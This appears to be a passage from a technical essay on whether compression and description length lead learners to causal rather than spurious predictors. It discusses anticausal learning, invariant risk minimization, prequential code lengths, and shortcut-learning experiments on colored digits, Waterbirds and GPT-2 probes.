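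We can make the noisy parity example anticausal by reversing the arrow between $X$ and $Y$. The label $Y$ is now a fair coin flip, $X$ is a random ten-bit string whose parity matches $Y$ with probability 3/4, and $S$ is a copy of $Y$ with a 10% error rate. The graph becomes $X \leftarrow Y \to S$, but the joint distribution and the label codes are the same as in the chain.

The meaning of "predict from the causal parents" does change. The label has none here, so the only such predictor ignores the inputs and uses one bit for every label. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls this predictor "vacuous". The choice is between two effects, and the graph gives no reason to prefer $X$ to $S$. To find a rule that works elsewhere, we need to know which machine will keep working the same way.

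Even the more stable effect predicts the label differently when the label's frequency changes. Suppose label 1 falls to one example in ten while the machine that prints $X$ stays the same. An odd parity still multiplies the odds of label 1 by three, but those odds now start at 1 to 9, so the probability is 25% instead of 75%. If $X$ caused the label, the probability would stay at 75% however the frequencies of the strings changed. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* notes that shifts like this usually rule out a single best predictor in anticausal problems, and proposes judging predictors at a fixed reference frequency of the labels.

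Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that anticausal rules tend to be harder. They list simple operations that are hard to undo, such as multiplying two primes. They also cite the work on shortest joint descriptions as evidence that predicting causes from effects takes a more complex rule. That conclusion doesn't follow, as the example of the two bell curves showed. They concede that anticausal learning can be easy when we want only a coarse property of the cause, which is the case with most labels.

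### Is reading a digit causal or anticausal?

Handwritten digits are the standard example of anticausal prediction, and researchers disagree about whether they are one.

Schölkopf and colleagues treat the image as an effect of the writer's intention. Kilbertus and colleagues refine this by saying that the actual cause is a brain state, and that "7" labels a large class of such states.

Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view in a dialogue between two imaginary students. One argues that most image classification is causal, because the labels come from people who looked at the images, and a trained model imitates those people. If several annotators check each image, the label is almost a fixed function of the pixels, and that function should be the same everywhere. This would explain why ordinary training works so well. The other student offers the exception of an X-ray labeled with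 a biopsy result, which nobody produced by looking at the X-ray. The dialogue continues in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), where the students contrast human-labeled datasets with the colored-digit dataset, which does contain an anticausal variable, the color.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), including Schölkopf, take a third position in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*. They suggest that hidden factors cause both the image and the label. If the label records these factors almost without error, we can treat it as the cause, and the problem is anticausal. The problem is causal if it is the image that records them almost without error. Against the purely causal view, they point out that the rules networks learn are often unstable and easy to fool. But annotators could read images in a perfectly stable way even if a network imitates them badly.

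Some evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a learner gets a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. If $X$ causes $Y$, the postulate implies that extra unlabeled inputs shouldn't help, because they give information only about $P(X)$. If $Y$ causes $X$, they can help. For example, when the cards' backgrounds vary in brightness, someone can work out the sigmoid from a large pile of unlabeled cards, and then needs only one bit to know which end means "water".

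Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by revisiting the results of three earlier studies and sorting the datasets by hand. In the first study, unlabeled data didn't significantly help on the single causal dataset, but did help on most of the datasets that were anticausal or had a hidden common cause. In the second, which had 26 datasets, unlabeled data didn't help on the three causal ones but helped on several of the others. In the third, on regression, errors fell on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible for this test with seven datasets) but did not clearly change on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

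These results fit the theory, but there are few causal datasets, and the paper describes its sorting of datasets as subjective. It also puts anticausal datasets and datasets with hidden common causes in one category, so the comparison can't decide between the first view of digits and Lu and colleagues' view. Even the annotator view might be consistent with the results, because people learned to read from the same sort of handwriting that they later label, so their reading habits and the distribution of images could well share information.

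Much of the disagreement is about which variable $Y$ is. If $Y$ is the entry in the data file, changing it does not change the image, but showing the annotator a different image would change the entry. If $Y$ is what the writer meant to write, the arrow runs from $Y$ to the image. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, draw a graph with both variables, a true label that leads to the image and an annotated label that depends on features of the object in it. As long as annotators almost never make mistakes, the two variables have almost the same values, and we can't tell from description lengths which one we are predicting. The difference matters when something changes, because we should worry about some digits becoming more common if the label is the writer's intention, and about new annotators if it is the annotator's entry.

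### Pizza, sushi and negation

The direction of causation is just as unclear for text. A reviewer may have a verdict in mind before writing, while an annotator has to read the review to label it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) calls the distinction "vexed" and, for a small example, treats the text as the cause.

The example is a grammar that generates restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Each has a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The label is the sentiment, which depends on the verb phrase and the adjective but not on the food. A number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the foods go with the sentiments:

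| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

Two more numbers, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, give the shares of positive and negative reviews, respectively, that contain no negation. The other positive reviews have the form "wasn't disappointing", and the other negative reviews have the form "wasn't delicious".

Let $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 0.9$, with only one positive and one negative adjective to keep the counting simple. Then 90% of pizza reviews are positive, and so are 90% of reviews that contain "delicious". The rules "pizza means positive" and "delicious means positive" are equally short, and each leaves 0.469 bits per label, so the label code gives no reason to prefer either.

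Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, whereas replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always does. Eisenstein expects the food correlation to fail in new data, since one can easily imagine reviewers who prefer sushi. If $\alpha$ becomes $-0.8$, the pizza rule is right only 10% of the time. The adjective's correlation comes from the meaning of the word, which rarely changes. Still, if negation became common and both $\beta$s fell to 0.4, the "delicious" rule would be right only 40% of the time. A rule that uses both the verb phrase and the adjective is exact for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It is a parity rule on two features, because negation reverses the adjective's meaning.

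Eisenstein argues against a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. In this grammar, avoiding all such correlations requires $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta_+ = \beta_- = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so that exactly half of all reviews contain a negation. Real text will almost never meet these conditions. If it did, neither the adjective nor the negation would predict the sentiment by itself, although changing either one would reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that we can't define a spurious correlation in any useful way without knowledge of the subject. In the grammar, that means knowing that "delicious" is a judgment and "pizza" is a food, which we can't tell from word frequencies.

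## Whether compressing everything favours the causal predictor

A label code doesn't count the bits needed to describe the inputs, so a spurious cue could give a shorter code than the label's parents. Someone who still expects compression to lead to causes can reply that a learner should compress all its data, including the inputs. The full inference follows, with its usually unstated premises in italics.

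1. No order describes the joint distribution in fewer bits than the causal order, up to a constant.
2. A learner that compresses looks for the shortest description of its training data.
3. *The learner describes the inputs as well as the labels.*
4. *It compares descriptions across changing conditions, so that the causal order is strictly the shortest and not just tied.*
5. The learner therefore has the label's mechanism, $P(Y \mid X)$, as a separate part of its description.
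6. *It predicts the label from that part alone.*
7. The learner therefore predicts the label from its causes.

Premise 1 follows from the postulate, which can fail when two mechanisms share a parameter. Premise 3 is false for an ordinary classifier, because its training loss measures only the bits needed to encode the labels. It is closer to true for a language model, which learns to predict every word of a text, or for a generative classifier, which models how each label gives rise to its inputs.

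The argument includes Premise 4 because description lengths can tie. In the parity example, the causal order and the reversed chain $S \to Y \to X$ both take 44 bits. A learner that chose the reversed chain would wrongly treat the cue as the label's cause and $P(Y \mid S)$ as the label's mechanism, and so would predict from the cue.

### Describing the inputs as well

Premise 3 does help the causal rule. Suppose the parity example has 25% label noise and a cue that copies the label with 10% errors. If we ignore the list of ten positions, each example takes 101.469 bits: 100 for $X$, 1 for the cue and 0.469 for the label given the cue. If we use 44 bits to describe the list, each example takes 101.280 bits: 100 for $X$, 0.811 for the label and 0.469 for the cue given the label.

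The list therefore saves 0.189 bits per example and shortens the total description after about 230 examples, compared with about 630 in the label code. With exact labels, the list saves one bit per example, and the threshold drops from 94 examples to 44.

The difference arises because we now have to describe the cue too, and the list helps to predict it. Of the 0.189 bits, only 0.070 are information that $X$ adds about the label once the cue is known. The other 0.119 are information about the cue, which was of no use when the receiver already had the cue.

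So a learner that describes everything will tend to find the causal rule sooner. It doesn't follow that the learner will predict with it. Once we have a description of the joint distribution, we can compute either single-input predictor by adding and dividing:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_s P(x,y,s)}{\sum_{y',s} P(x,y',s)}, \qquad P(y \mid s) = \frac{\sum_x P(x,y,s)}{\sum_{x,y'} P(x,y',s)}.$$

The instructions are the same for every joint distribution. Writing $P^*$ for the shortest description of $P(X,Y,S)$, we get

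$$K(P(Y \mid X) \mid P^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(P(Y \mid S) \mid P^*) \stackrel{+}{=} 0.$$

The same goes for $P(Y \mid X,S)$, and for any other predictor that we can compute from the joint distribution with a fixed set of instructions. (The description must be accurate enough to survive the division. A particular string of 100 coin flips has probability $2^{-100}$, so rounding the joint probabilities to a few decimal places would destroy everything. The sum over $x$ also has about $10^{30}$ terms, although a learner that stores the factors separately can avoid it.)

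For the publisher with 1,048,576 species, the rule that used the animal was more than a million bits longer than the rule that used the background. That gap disappears once all the cards have been described, because specifying which of the three predictors to use then takes less than two bits, plus the fixed instructions.

Once length no longer matters, the choice between rules depends on accuracy. In the noisy parity example, the rule that uses both inputs leaves the fewest bits per label to encode, and a learner that describes everything can use it from about 230 examples instead of 630. But that rule fails when the cue reverses, so describing the inputs only gives the learner the fragile rule earlier.

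Premise 3 also has a practical difficulty, because inputs are usually much bigger than labels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels stored in 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits, while its label takes about 3.3 bits. Shortening the stored image by a tenth of a percent would save more bits than a perfect rule for the label. A learner with limited capacity could therefore compress the images very well but learn little about predicting the label.

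### Knowing which factor belongs to the label

The causal factorization adds the knowledge of which factor is the label's own mechanism. When the background's brightness followed one of two bell curves, the causal order was 20 bits shorter than the order starting from the brightness. A learner that compared the two orders could work out that the shorter description contains the naturalist's list rather than the 20-bit sigmoid.

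This knowledge doesn't by itself favor predicting from the list. The ordinary rules of probability turn the causal factors into the combined rule. To predict from $X$ alone, we have to leave out a known factor that is correct for the training data. In the noisy parity example, leaving it out adds 0.412 bits per label. Premise 6 therefore requires a compressing learner to make its compression worse.

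There can still be a good reason to store the two factors separately, but it has to come from something other than comparing lengths. For example, if we hear that the painter is about to retire, separate storage makes it easy to drop the painter's factor and keep the naturalist's.

Now suppose the naturalist retires instead, and the replacement sorts the same species by a different arbitrary list. The old list will be right on about half the cards. The background will still be right on nine in ten, provided the painter stays and half the cards are still labeled "water". So we should now predict the label from its effect, the background, and drop the label's own mechanism. The same causal factorization is useful in both cases, but we can't tell from the finished cards who will retire.

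### Pooling two environments

Perhaps the data can supply the reason, if they come from environments where the cue's reliability already varies. Suppose half the examples come from an environment where the cue is wrong 10% of the time, and half from one where it is wrong 20% of the time. In both, the label differs from the parity 25% of the time.

A learner that simply pools the examples sees a cue that is wrong 15% of the time. The cue then leaves

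$$-0.15\log_2 0.15 - 0.85\log_2 0.85 = 0.610 \text{ bits per label},$$

compared with 0.811 for the parity rule. Pooling has made the cue less useful than it was in the better environment, but it is still well ahead. The list of positions becomes worth including after about 450 examples, and even then the shortest label code uses it together with the cue.

In terms of description length, telling the learner which environment each example came from hides the cue rather than exposing it.

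| Rule | Bits per label with one cue error rate for the pool | Bits per label with a separate rate for each environment |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Cue | 0.610 | 0.595 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.499 |

If a second error rate takes seven bits to state, including it shortens the description for a learner that follows the cue once there are more than about 490 examples. The learner can then make better use of the cue by weighting it according to its reliability in each environment.

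On the colored digits, networks trained in the ordinary way on the pooled images mostly followed the color. Arjovsky reports that invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% after the correlation between color and label reversed. An ordinary network given only gray images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling set by the label noise.

The method tests whether a relation is stable across environments, and passing that test means accepting a *longer* label code on the training data.

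The test can need less data than learning the causal rule. With 100 examples from each environment, the difference between 10% and 20% is about two standard errors, whereas including the list of positions shortens the pooled label code only after about 450 examples. Arjovsky suggests that environments could help in this situation, where measuring a cue's reliability takes less data than learning the real rule.

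Whether we should then drop the cue depends on how much we expect painters to vary. If two painters make mistakes on 10% and 20% of cards, we would expect a third to make mistakes on perhaps 15%, not to paint the wrong background 90% of the time, as effectively happens in the test environment for the colored digits. Arjovsky acknowledges that his theory allows for arbitrary changes in spurious correlations, when real ones probably vary in a more structured way. If we expect only modest changes, ignoring the cue throws away useful information.

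### Describing what changed

A learner can make more use of several environments if it describes everything and writes down each mechanism separately. Suppose five of the sixteen equally common species count as water animals. One painter gets 10% of backgrounds wrong and another 20%.

| | First painter | Second painter |
|---|---|---|
| Painter's error rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of cards with a pond | 0.35 | 0.39 |
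| Chance of "water" given a pond | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Chance of "water" given a meadow | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the causal order, only the first row changes. If we start from the background, we need the other three rows instead, and all three change. At seven bits a number, each new painter adds 7 bits to the causal description and 21 to the reverse one. Both also include the naturalist's 12-bit list once, so with ten painters the causal description takes 82 bits and the reverse one takes 222. The causal order's advantage was a fixed number of bits for a single distribution, but here it grows by 14 bits with every painter.

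Changing conditions can also break ties. When $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus bell-shaped noise, one environment gives descriptions of equal length in both directions. Let $X$ have variance 1 and let $Y$ be $X$ plus noise of variance 1. If a second environment raises the variance of $X$ to 4, only that number changes in the causal order. In the reverse order, three numbers change: the variance of $Y$ goes from 2 to 5, and the slope for predicting $X$ from $Y$ and the leftover variance both go from 0.5 to 0.8.

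So premise 4 can help show which order is causal, depending on which mechanisms change. We can't learn from new painters alone whether the animal determines the label or the label determines the animal, because an order that starts with the label also contains the painter's error rate as a separate factor. We could learn this from new print runs, which would change $P(X)$ alone in the causal order but usually both $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ in the other.

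Liang and colleagues develop this idea into a general scheme in which a program stores each mechanism once and any number of environments can reuse it. One of their experiments has ten environments and 18 candidate distributions for the input. By their formula, choosing a distribution separately for each environment takes 42 bits. If only two distributions occur, listing those two and then assigning them takes 18 bits, but with seven there is no saving. The result depends on the coding scheme. If every distribution is written as a table of the same size, all models are equally long, so length gives no reason to prefer one. Their theorem on causal factorizations shows that, when the scheme uses tables, separate tables for the factors are shorter than one table for all the variables. This is weaker than showing that the causal order gives a shorter description than other orders. The preference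 based on length also disappears with unlimited data. They suggest that large language models may pick up causal structure through such compression, but leave open whether these models actually store and reuse mechanisms.

Even where this works, it supports premises 4 and 5 but does not affect premise 6. A learner that has stored ten painters' error rates has evidence that painters vary, but its best prediction for a card by one of those ten still uses the background.

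### The argument from recurring change

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, make the strongest case for the other side.

They want to explain why brains and deep networks develop similar internal representations despite coming about in such different ways. They propose that this happens because both have to predict under changing conditions with limited resources. A predictor that relies on an unstable correlation needs more and more extra bits as conditions change, which they call an "exception tax". If it relies on a stable relation instead, it needs bits only once, to learn that relation.

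Their minimal example has two contexts that alternate without warning. The label always equals one feature, $X_2$. Another feature, $X_1$, equals the label in one context and is its opposite in the other. If the contexts are equally common, a predictor that sees only $X_1$ needs one bit per label, while one that uses $X_2$ needs none once it has learned the rule, a difference of about 1,000 bits after 1,000 labels.

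A large enough learner could avoid the tax by recognizing each context and storing a correction for it. Dittrich and Kinne reply that the corrections take up space too. If the shortcut rule takes $L_0$ bits, the stable rule $L_{\text{inv}}$ bits, and each correction at least $c$ bits, the stable rule becomes the shorter one when the number of environments exceeds

$$E^* = \frac{L_{\text{inv}} - L_0}{c}.$$

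In the parity example with exact labels, the list takes 44 bits. If each environment needs its own seven-bit error rate for the cue, $E^*$ is about 6.3, so the parity rule is shorter once there are seven or more environments.

This is correct for the example, but the stable feature there predicts the label perfectly. Any rule that predicts worse on average needs more bits to encode the labels, and the gap grows with the number of labels, whether or not the rule is causal. In the pooled environments with noisy labels, the parity rule needs 0.201 more bits per label than the cue, or about 2,000 more over 10,000 labels.

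Noisy labels also undermine the argument about corrections. The formula for $E^*$ assumes that the stable rule predicts about as well in each environment as the corrected shortcut does. With 25% label noise, the parity rule needs 0.342 more bits per label than a cue with a known error rate of 10%. A seven-bit correction therefore saves more bits than it uses once an environment supplies about 21 labels, however many environments there are. The same is true where the cue is known to be wrong 90% of the time, because predicting the opposite is wrong only 10% of the time.

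If the learner can't tell the environments apart, large and frequent reversals of the cue can still favour the parity rule, although pooling the 10% and 20% environments did not. Suppose the cue is wrong 10% of the time in most examples and 90% of the time in the rest. The parity rule predicts better than the cue once the reversed examples make up more than about 19% of the pool. When they make up half, the cue carries no information about the label, and the best predictor uses the parity alone.

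Stable relations still need not be causal ones, and Dittrich and Kinne are careful about this in the body of the paper. They give four kinds of counterexample:

- Symmetries. A duck remains a duck when we shift the picture to the left, so a representation that ignores position is stable and compact without corresponding to any particular cause.
- Stable confounding and selection. If all the scans come from the same two hospitals and the referral habits never change, the hospital's marker goes on predicting the diagnosis.
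- Artifacts of measurement. A camera's quirks or an annotation convention may run through every dataset.
- Regularities such as periodicity or parity, which can persist and save bits without matching anything we could intervene on. In the main example here, the parity is the label's mechanism only because we set it up that way.

They add two conditions to get from stable relations to causal mechanisms. The process must consist of roughly separate mechanisms, and the changes must disturb those mechanisms roughly one at a time. They treat both conditions as empirical facts about an environment, which information theory can't establish. If nobody can intervene and nature doesn't vary the mechanisms separately, they expect compression to select stable correlations that may not be causal.

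Their conclusion is much less guarded. It describes representations aligned with mechanisms as inevitable, and treats the discovery of causal structure as a matter of time. The conditions they set out earlier don't support that, and they themselves list a general proof that shortcuts fall behind stable rules as an open problem. They do commit to tests, and would count their central claim as having failed if efficient compression and robustness to changed conditions had a correlation below 0.2 across well-powered, controlled experiments.

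## Tests on trained neural networks

The learners in the examples so far always find the shortest code. Training a real network only adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, and the loss does not usually include the length of the resulting rule. Marty and colleagues tested whether networks nevertheless switch rules at the dataset sizes where the shortest label code changes.

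Their ideal learner chooses the label predictor $p$ that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x).$$

This is the average length of the label code for $N$ examples, minus the entropy, which is the same for every predictor. $L(p)$ is the length of the predictor, and the last factor is the number of extra bits per label it needs because it differs from the true conditional distribution $p^*$.

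### Digits with a color and a watermark

The task is a version of Colored MNIST. The images come from EMNIST, a larger collection of 280,000 handwritten digits, and the network has to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Marty and colleagues flip some of the labels at random and assign every image to one of two environments. In the first, they color the digit green for label 0 and red for label 1, and in the second they do the opposite. The color predicts the label 75% of the time if three quarters of the images belong to the first environment, but is no help on its own if only half do.

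Some datasets also have a watermark in the rightmost column of the image, a pattern of 32 pixels that are each on or off. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, so anyone who has learned which patterns belong to which bank can tell the environment from the watermark. The environment and the color together determine the label, including any random flip. When the environments are balanced, neither the color nor the watermark alone predicts the label, which is a parity of the color and the environment. Reading the environment from the watermark takes a long table, as with the clerk's identity codes.

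The two main experiments use these settings. The last three rows give the remaining bits per label for a rule that reads the features perfectly.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the first environment | 75% | 50% |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns | None | 50 per environment |
| Color alone | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| Digit alone | 0 bits | 0.610 bits |
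| Color and watermark | – | 0 bits |

In scenario A, the digit predicts the label more accurately than the color but is harder to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will follow the color in small datasets and the digit in larger ones. In scenario B, the watermark rule is more accurate than the digit but takes longer to learn. The theory predicts that networks will use the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switch to the watermarks when there is enough data to learn them.

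### Measuring a rule's length by how fast a network learns it

To predict where these changes happen, we need the length of each rule, but we can't compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a rule that reads digits. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding instead, which Blier and Ollivier had already applied to deep networks.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network's probabilities. They both train on that label, and she encodes the second label with the result. They continue in this way, so that each label's cost depends on a network trained on all the labels before it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) defines the code length as the running total of these costs:

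$$L_{\mathrm{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Alice never sends any weights, yet at the end Bob can train the same final network $p_N$ as she can. The total must therefore include the information in that network. To separate it out, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\bigr].$$

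A rule's length can be measured as the area between the network's learning curve, which plots loss against the number of examples, and the curve's final level. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples.

The parity example with exact labels shows why this is a reasonable measure of length. A learner could start with all 17 trillion lists of ten positions and discard each list that gets a label wrong. It would lose about one bit per label until around the 44th, when only the right list is likely to remain, and almost nothing afterwards. The area is 44 bits, the same as the length of the list. A learner that follows the cue and estimates the cue's reliability from the matches so far loses only about 4 bits over the first 100 examples.

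But the calculated length depends on the learner. If a network needed a million examples to find the ten positions, the same calculation would give the parity rule a length of about a million bits.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrain only at exponentially spaced dataset sizes and use each network to encode the next block of labels. For each candidate rule, they train networks on data in which they shuffle everything the rule is not supposed to use. They also include candidates from partway along each learning curve, such as a network that recognizes some strokes but can't yet read all the digits. These intermediate candidates have shorter descriptions and leave more uncertainty about the label.

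### Where the networks switched

Marty and colleagues then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the unshuffled data, at many dataset sizes. They averaged ten runs for sizes up to 500 and three for larger ones.

To find out which feature a trained network used, the researchers shuffled each feature across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In scenario A, for instance, a network that followed only the color would fall from 75% to about 50% if they shuffled the colors, but would stay at 75% if they shuffled the digits. They take the observed switch to be the dataset size at which shuffling one feature starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

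The networks behaved as predicted in both scenarios. In scenario A, they relied first on color and then on the digit. In scenario B, their use of the digit peaked at intermediate sizes and declined as they learned the watermarks. Marty and colleagues report that the switches happened at the predicted sizes, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches all at once.

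Scenario A gives the lower edge of the robustness window and scenario B the upper edge. By the crossover formula, with perfect reading of every feature, they are

$$N_{\min} = \frac{L_{\text{digit}} - L_{\text{color}}}{0.811}, \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{L_{\text{watermark}} - L_{\text{digit}}}{0.610}.$$

If the digit rule were 100 bits longer, the lower edge would therefore rise by about 123 examples and the upper edge would fall by about 164.

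Marty and colleagues also found that the networks abandoned the color sooner when noise was added to it in scenario A, and abandoned the digit sooner when noise was added to its relation to the label in scenario B. Both effects follow from the formula, because the noise widens the gap in bits per label.

They contradict themselves about the third change, the size of the watermark banks. They write in the main text that larger banks delay the switch to the watermark, but in a figure caption that making a feature more complex makes the switch happen earlier. The main text agrees with their equation and with the clerk's identity codes, where a larger bank also delayed the switch. In an ideal code, going from 50 to 100 patterns per environment adds about 100 bits to the table and delays the switch by about 160 examples.

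Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues also report that the plotted points lie close to the line where predicted and observed values are equal. This matters because the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were half the observed value.

### Short for a network, or short for a program

This is good evidence that the label code describes something real about these networks. The predictions come from learning curves for one set of features at a time, and they could easily have failed when the features competed. For example, a network that had learned the color might have made so few errors that it never learned the digit.

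Marty and colleagues estimate description lengths with the same kind of network whose behavior they predict, so "short" means "quick for this network to learn". Their result therefore isn't evidence that networks minimize Kolmogorov complexity. They acknowledge that the length depends on the learning algorithm, which may have prior knowledge of the task built in.

In scenario B, the two meanings of "short" probably favor different rules. The receiver already has the images and can see the 100 watermark patterns, so Alice only needs to send about 96 bits to say which 50 belong to the first environment, plus a brief instruction to look at the last column and the color. A program that reads handwriting is very unlikely to fit into 96 bits, or 12 bytes. The watermark rule is more accurate than the digit rule and, in a general-purpose language, almost certainly shorter, so the digit rule should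 not give the shortest code at any size. The networks used the digit anyway, because networks of this kind learn strokes more quickly than arbitrary tables of pixels.

The results might also be explained by a simpler theory, that a network uses whichever feature already gives it the best predictions at a given dataset size. In the parity example, the learner that discards lists predicts better than the cue from about the 44th label, but the total code for the parity rule stays longer than the cue's until the 94th. Marty and colleagues compare the observed switches only with the point where the total code lengths cross. A noisier cue makes both crossings earlier, so we can't tell from the correlation which one the networks follow.

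Another limitation, which they mention, is that their candidate rules use separate features while real networks blend them. Scenario A has no label noise, so a perfect digit reader gains nothing from the color. Scenario B has balanced environments, so the color adds nothing unless the network can also read the watermark. If we combined Scenario B's 15% label noise with Scenario A's 75% color accuracy, the digit alone would leave 0.610 bits per label, and adding the color would reduce this to 0.511. Color is very easy to learn, so the blended rule would soon have a shorter code than the digit alone, and the robustness window would shrink to almost nothing.

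### How predictive a feature is and how easily a network can use it

Earlier experiments had shown that accuracy alone doesn't determine which feature a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, which they call its *availability*.

In the simplest data that Hermann and colleagues use, each example has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Both tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and the sign of the core feature gives the right class 90% of the time. They multiply each number by a scale factor and by a fixed random direction in the 100-dimensional input space, then add the two resulting vectors. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available but no more informative.

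The best possible classifier for these data may partly use the shortcut, so bias here means reliance on the shortcut beyond that level. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed relatively little bias.

This result is hard to explain by program length. Judged by sign alone, the shortcut leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty per label and the core feature leaves 0.469. Over the 3,200 training examples, using the core feature would shorten the description of the labels by about 450 bits, while a program needs only a few bits to rescale an input. Prequential length can explain the result, because a network may learn the larger signal from fewer examples.

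Hermann and colleagues also analyze very wide two-layer networks mathematically, using several approximations. They find that a linear network has no bias toward the more available feature. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and class mean. By that formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times as large.

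The same thing happened with pictures. When trained on images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's color predicted the label less accurately. In the Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's color each improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match. So whether a background is a "short" cue depends partly on how much of the picture it fills.

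### Are real spurious cues simpler?

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan tested this in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (2023) by training a deliberately weak model to recognize each feature separately. They used a linear model for the colored digits and a shallow image network for the birds.

| | Weak model, spurious cue | Weak model, intended feature | Strong model, intended feature |
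|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 100% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds | 78.4% | 60.4% | 96.2% |

The spurious cue was easier in both cases. When the weak models were trained on the actual task, the linear model scored 84.9% on the training digits but 10.7% on test digits where the color had mostly reversed, so it was relying almost entirely on color.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was an exception. The task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender, because few blond men appear in the collection. Vasudeva and colleagues found no significant difference in complexity between the two features, so their remedy, which penalizes a network for sharing information with a weak model beyond what the label explains, gave little improvement.

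They then define spurious features as simple features that correlate reasonably well with the label. This definition works as a practical guide when nobody knows the causal graph. But it would exclude a bank of watermarks, which is spurious but slow to learn, and it would include a simple causal feature. They accept that features they call spurious may sometimes be relevant to the task.

### Settings that change the bias

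Which feature a network relies on also depends on training details that a label code leaves out. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), networks trained on colored digits learned the color quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches, meaning fewer examples per weight update, reduced the reliance on color. Batch size changes neither the data nor the length of any program, so a theory based on those two alone can't predict this effect. A prequential estimate could include it if the researcher measured the learning curves with the same batch size.

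Li, Gai and Zhang also found that adding random noise to the pixels increased the reliance on color. This is less of a problem for the theory because the noise changes the inputs. It can obscure a pen stroke, while the color remains visible across the whole digit. Their mathematical explanation of the batch-size effect assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the color and the digit, which may not be true of ordinary networks.

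Not all networks favor simple rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that networks with the usual settings favor simple functions when the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s. But the preference disappears with some activation functions and initial weights that people rarely use for training. In the extreme case, every function is equally likely before training starts.

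### Measured lengths in language models

Researchers have measured how many bits it takes to encode a feature of a text when the receiver has a language model's internal representation of that text. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed this measurement in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. One way to compute the number of bits is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on more and more of the data and add up its prequential code length.

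*MultiContrievers* (2024) turns the result into a compression ratio:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n\log_2 k}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $k$ the number of classes and $L_{\text{online}}$ the prequential code length. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 200 bits, for example, the ratio is 5. A high ratio means that the feature is easy to extract. *MultiContrievers* cites earlier work in which models judging grammar relied on spurious features when these were very extractable, and other work in which the extractability of gender predicted gender bias in two tasks.

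*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives lengths for spurious and intended features in GPT-2, an early language model. It covers six pairs of features in sentiment tasks and four in toxicity tasks. Here are some of the averages over five runs.

| Task | Spurious feature | Intended feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, whitespace count | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
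| Sentiment, "film" or "movie" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment, start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |
| Toxicity, whitespace count | 245 | 829 | 0.29 |
| Toxicity, start | 851 | 249 | 3.42 |

The spurious feature had the shorter code in five of the ten pairs and the longer code in the other five, so being spurious does not by itself make a feature's code short. The study found that fine-tuning favors whichever feature is easier to extract.

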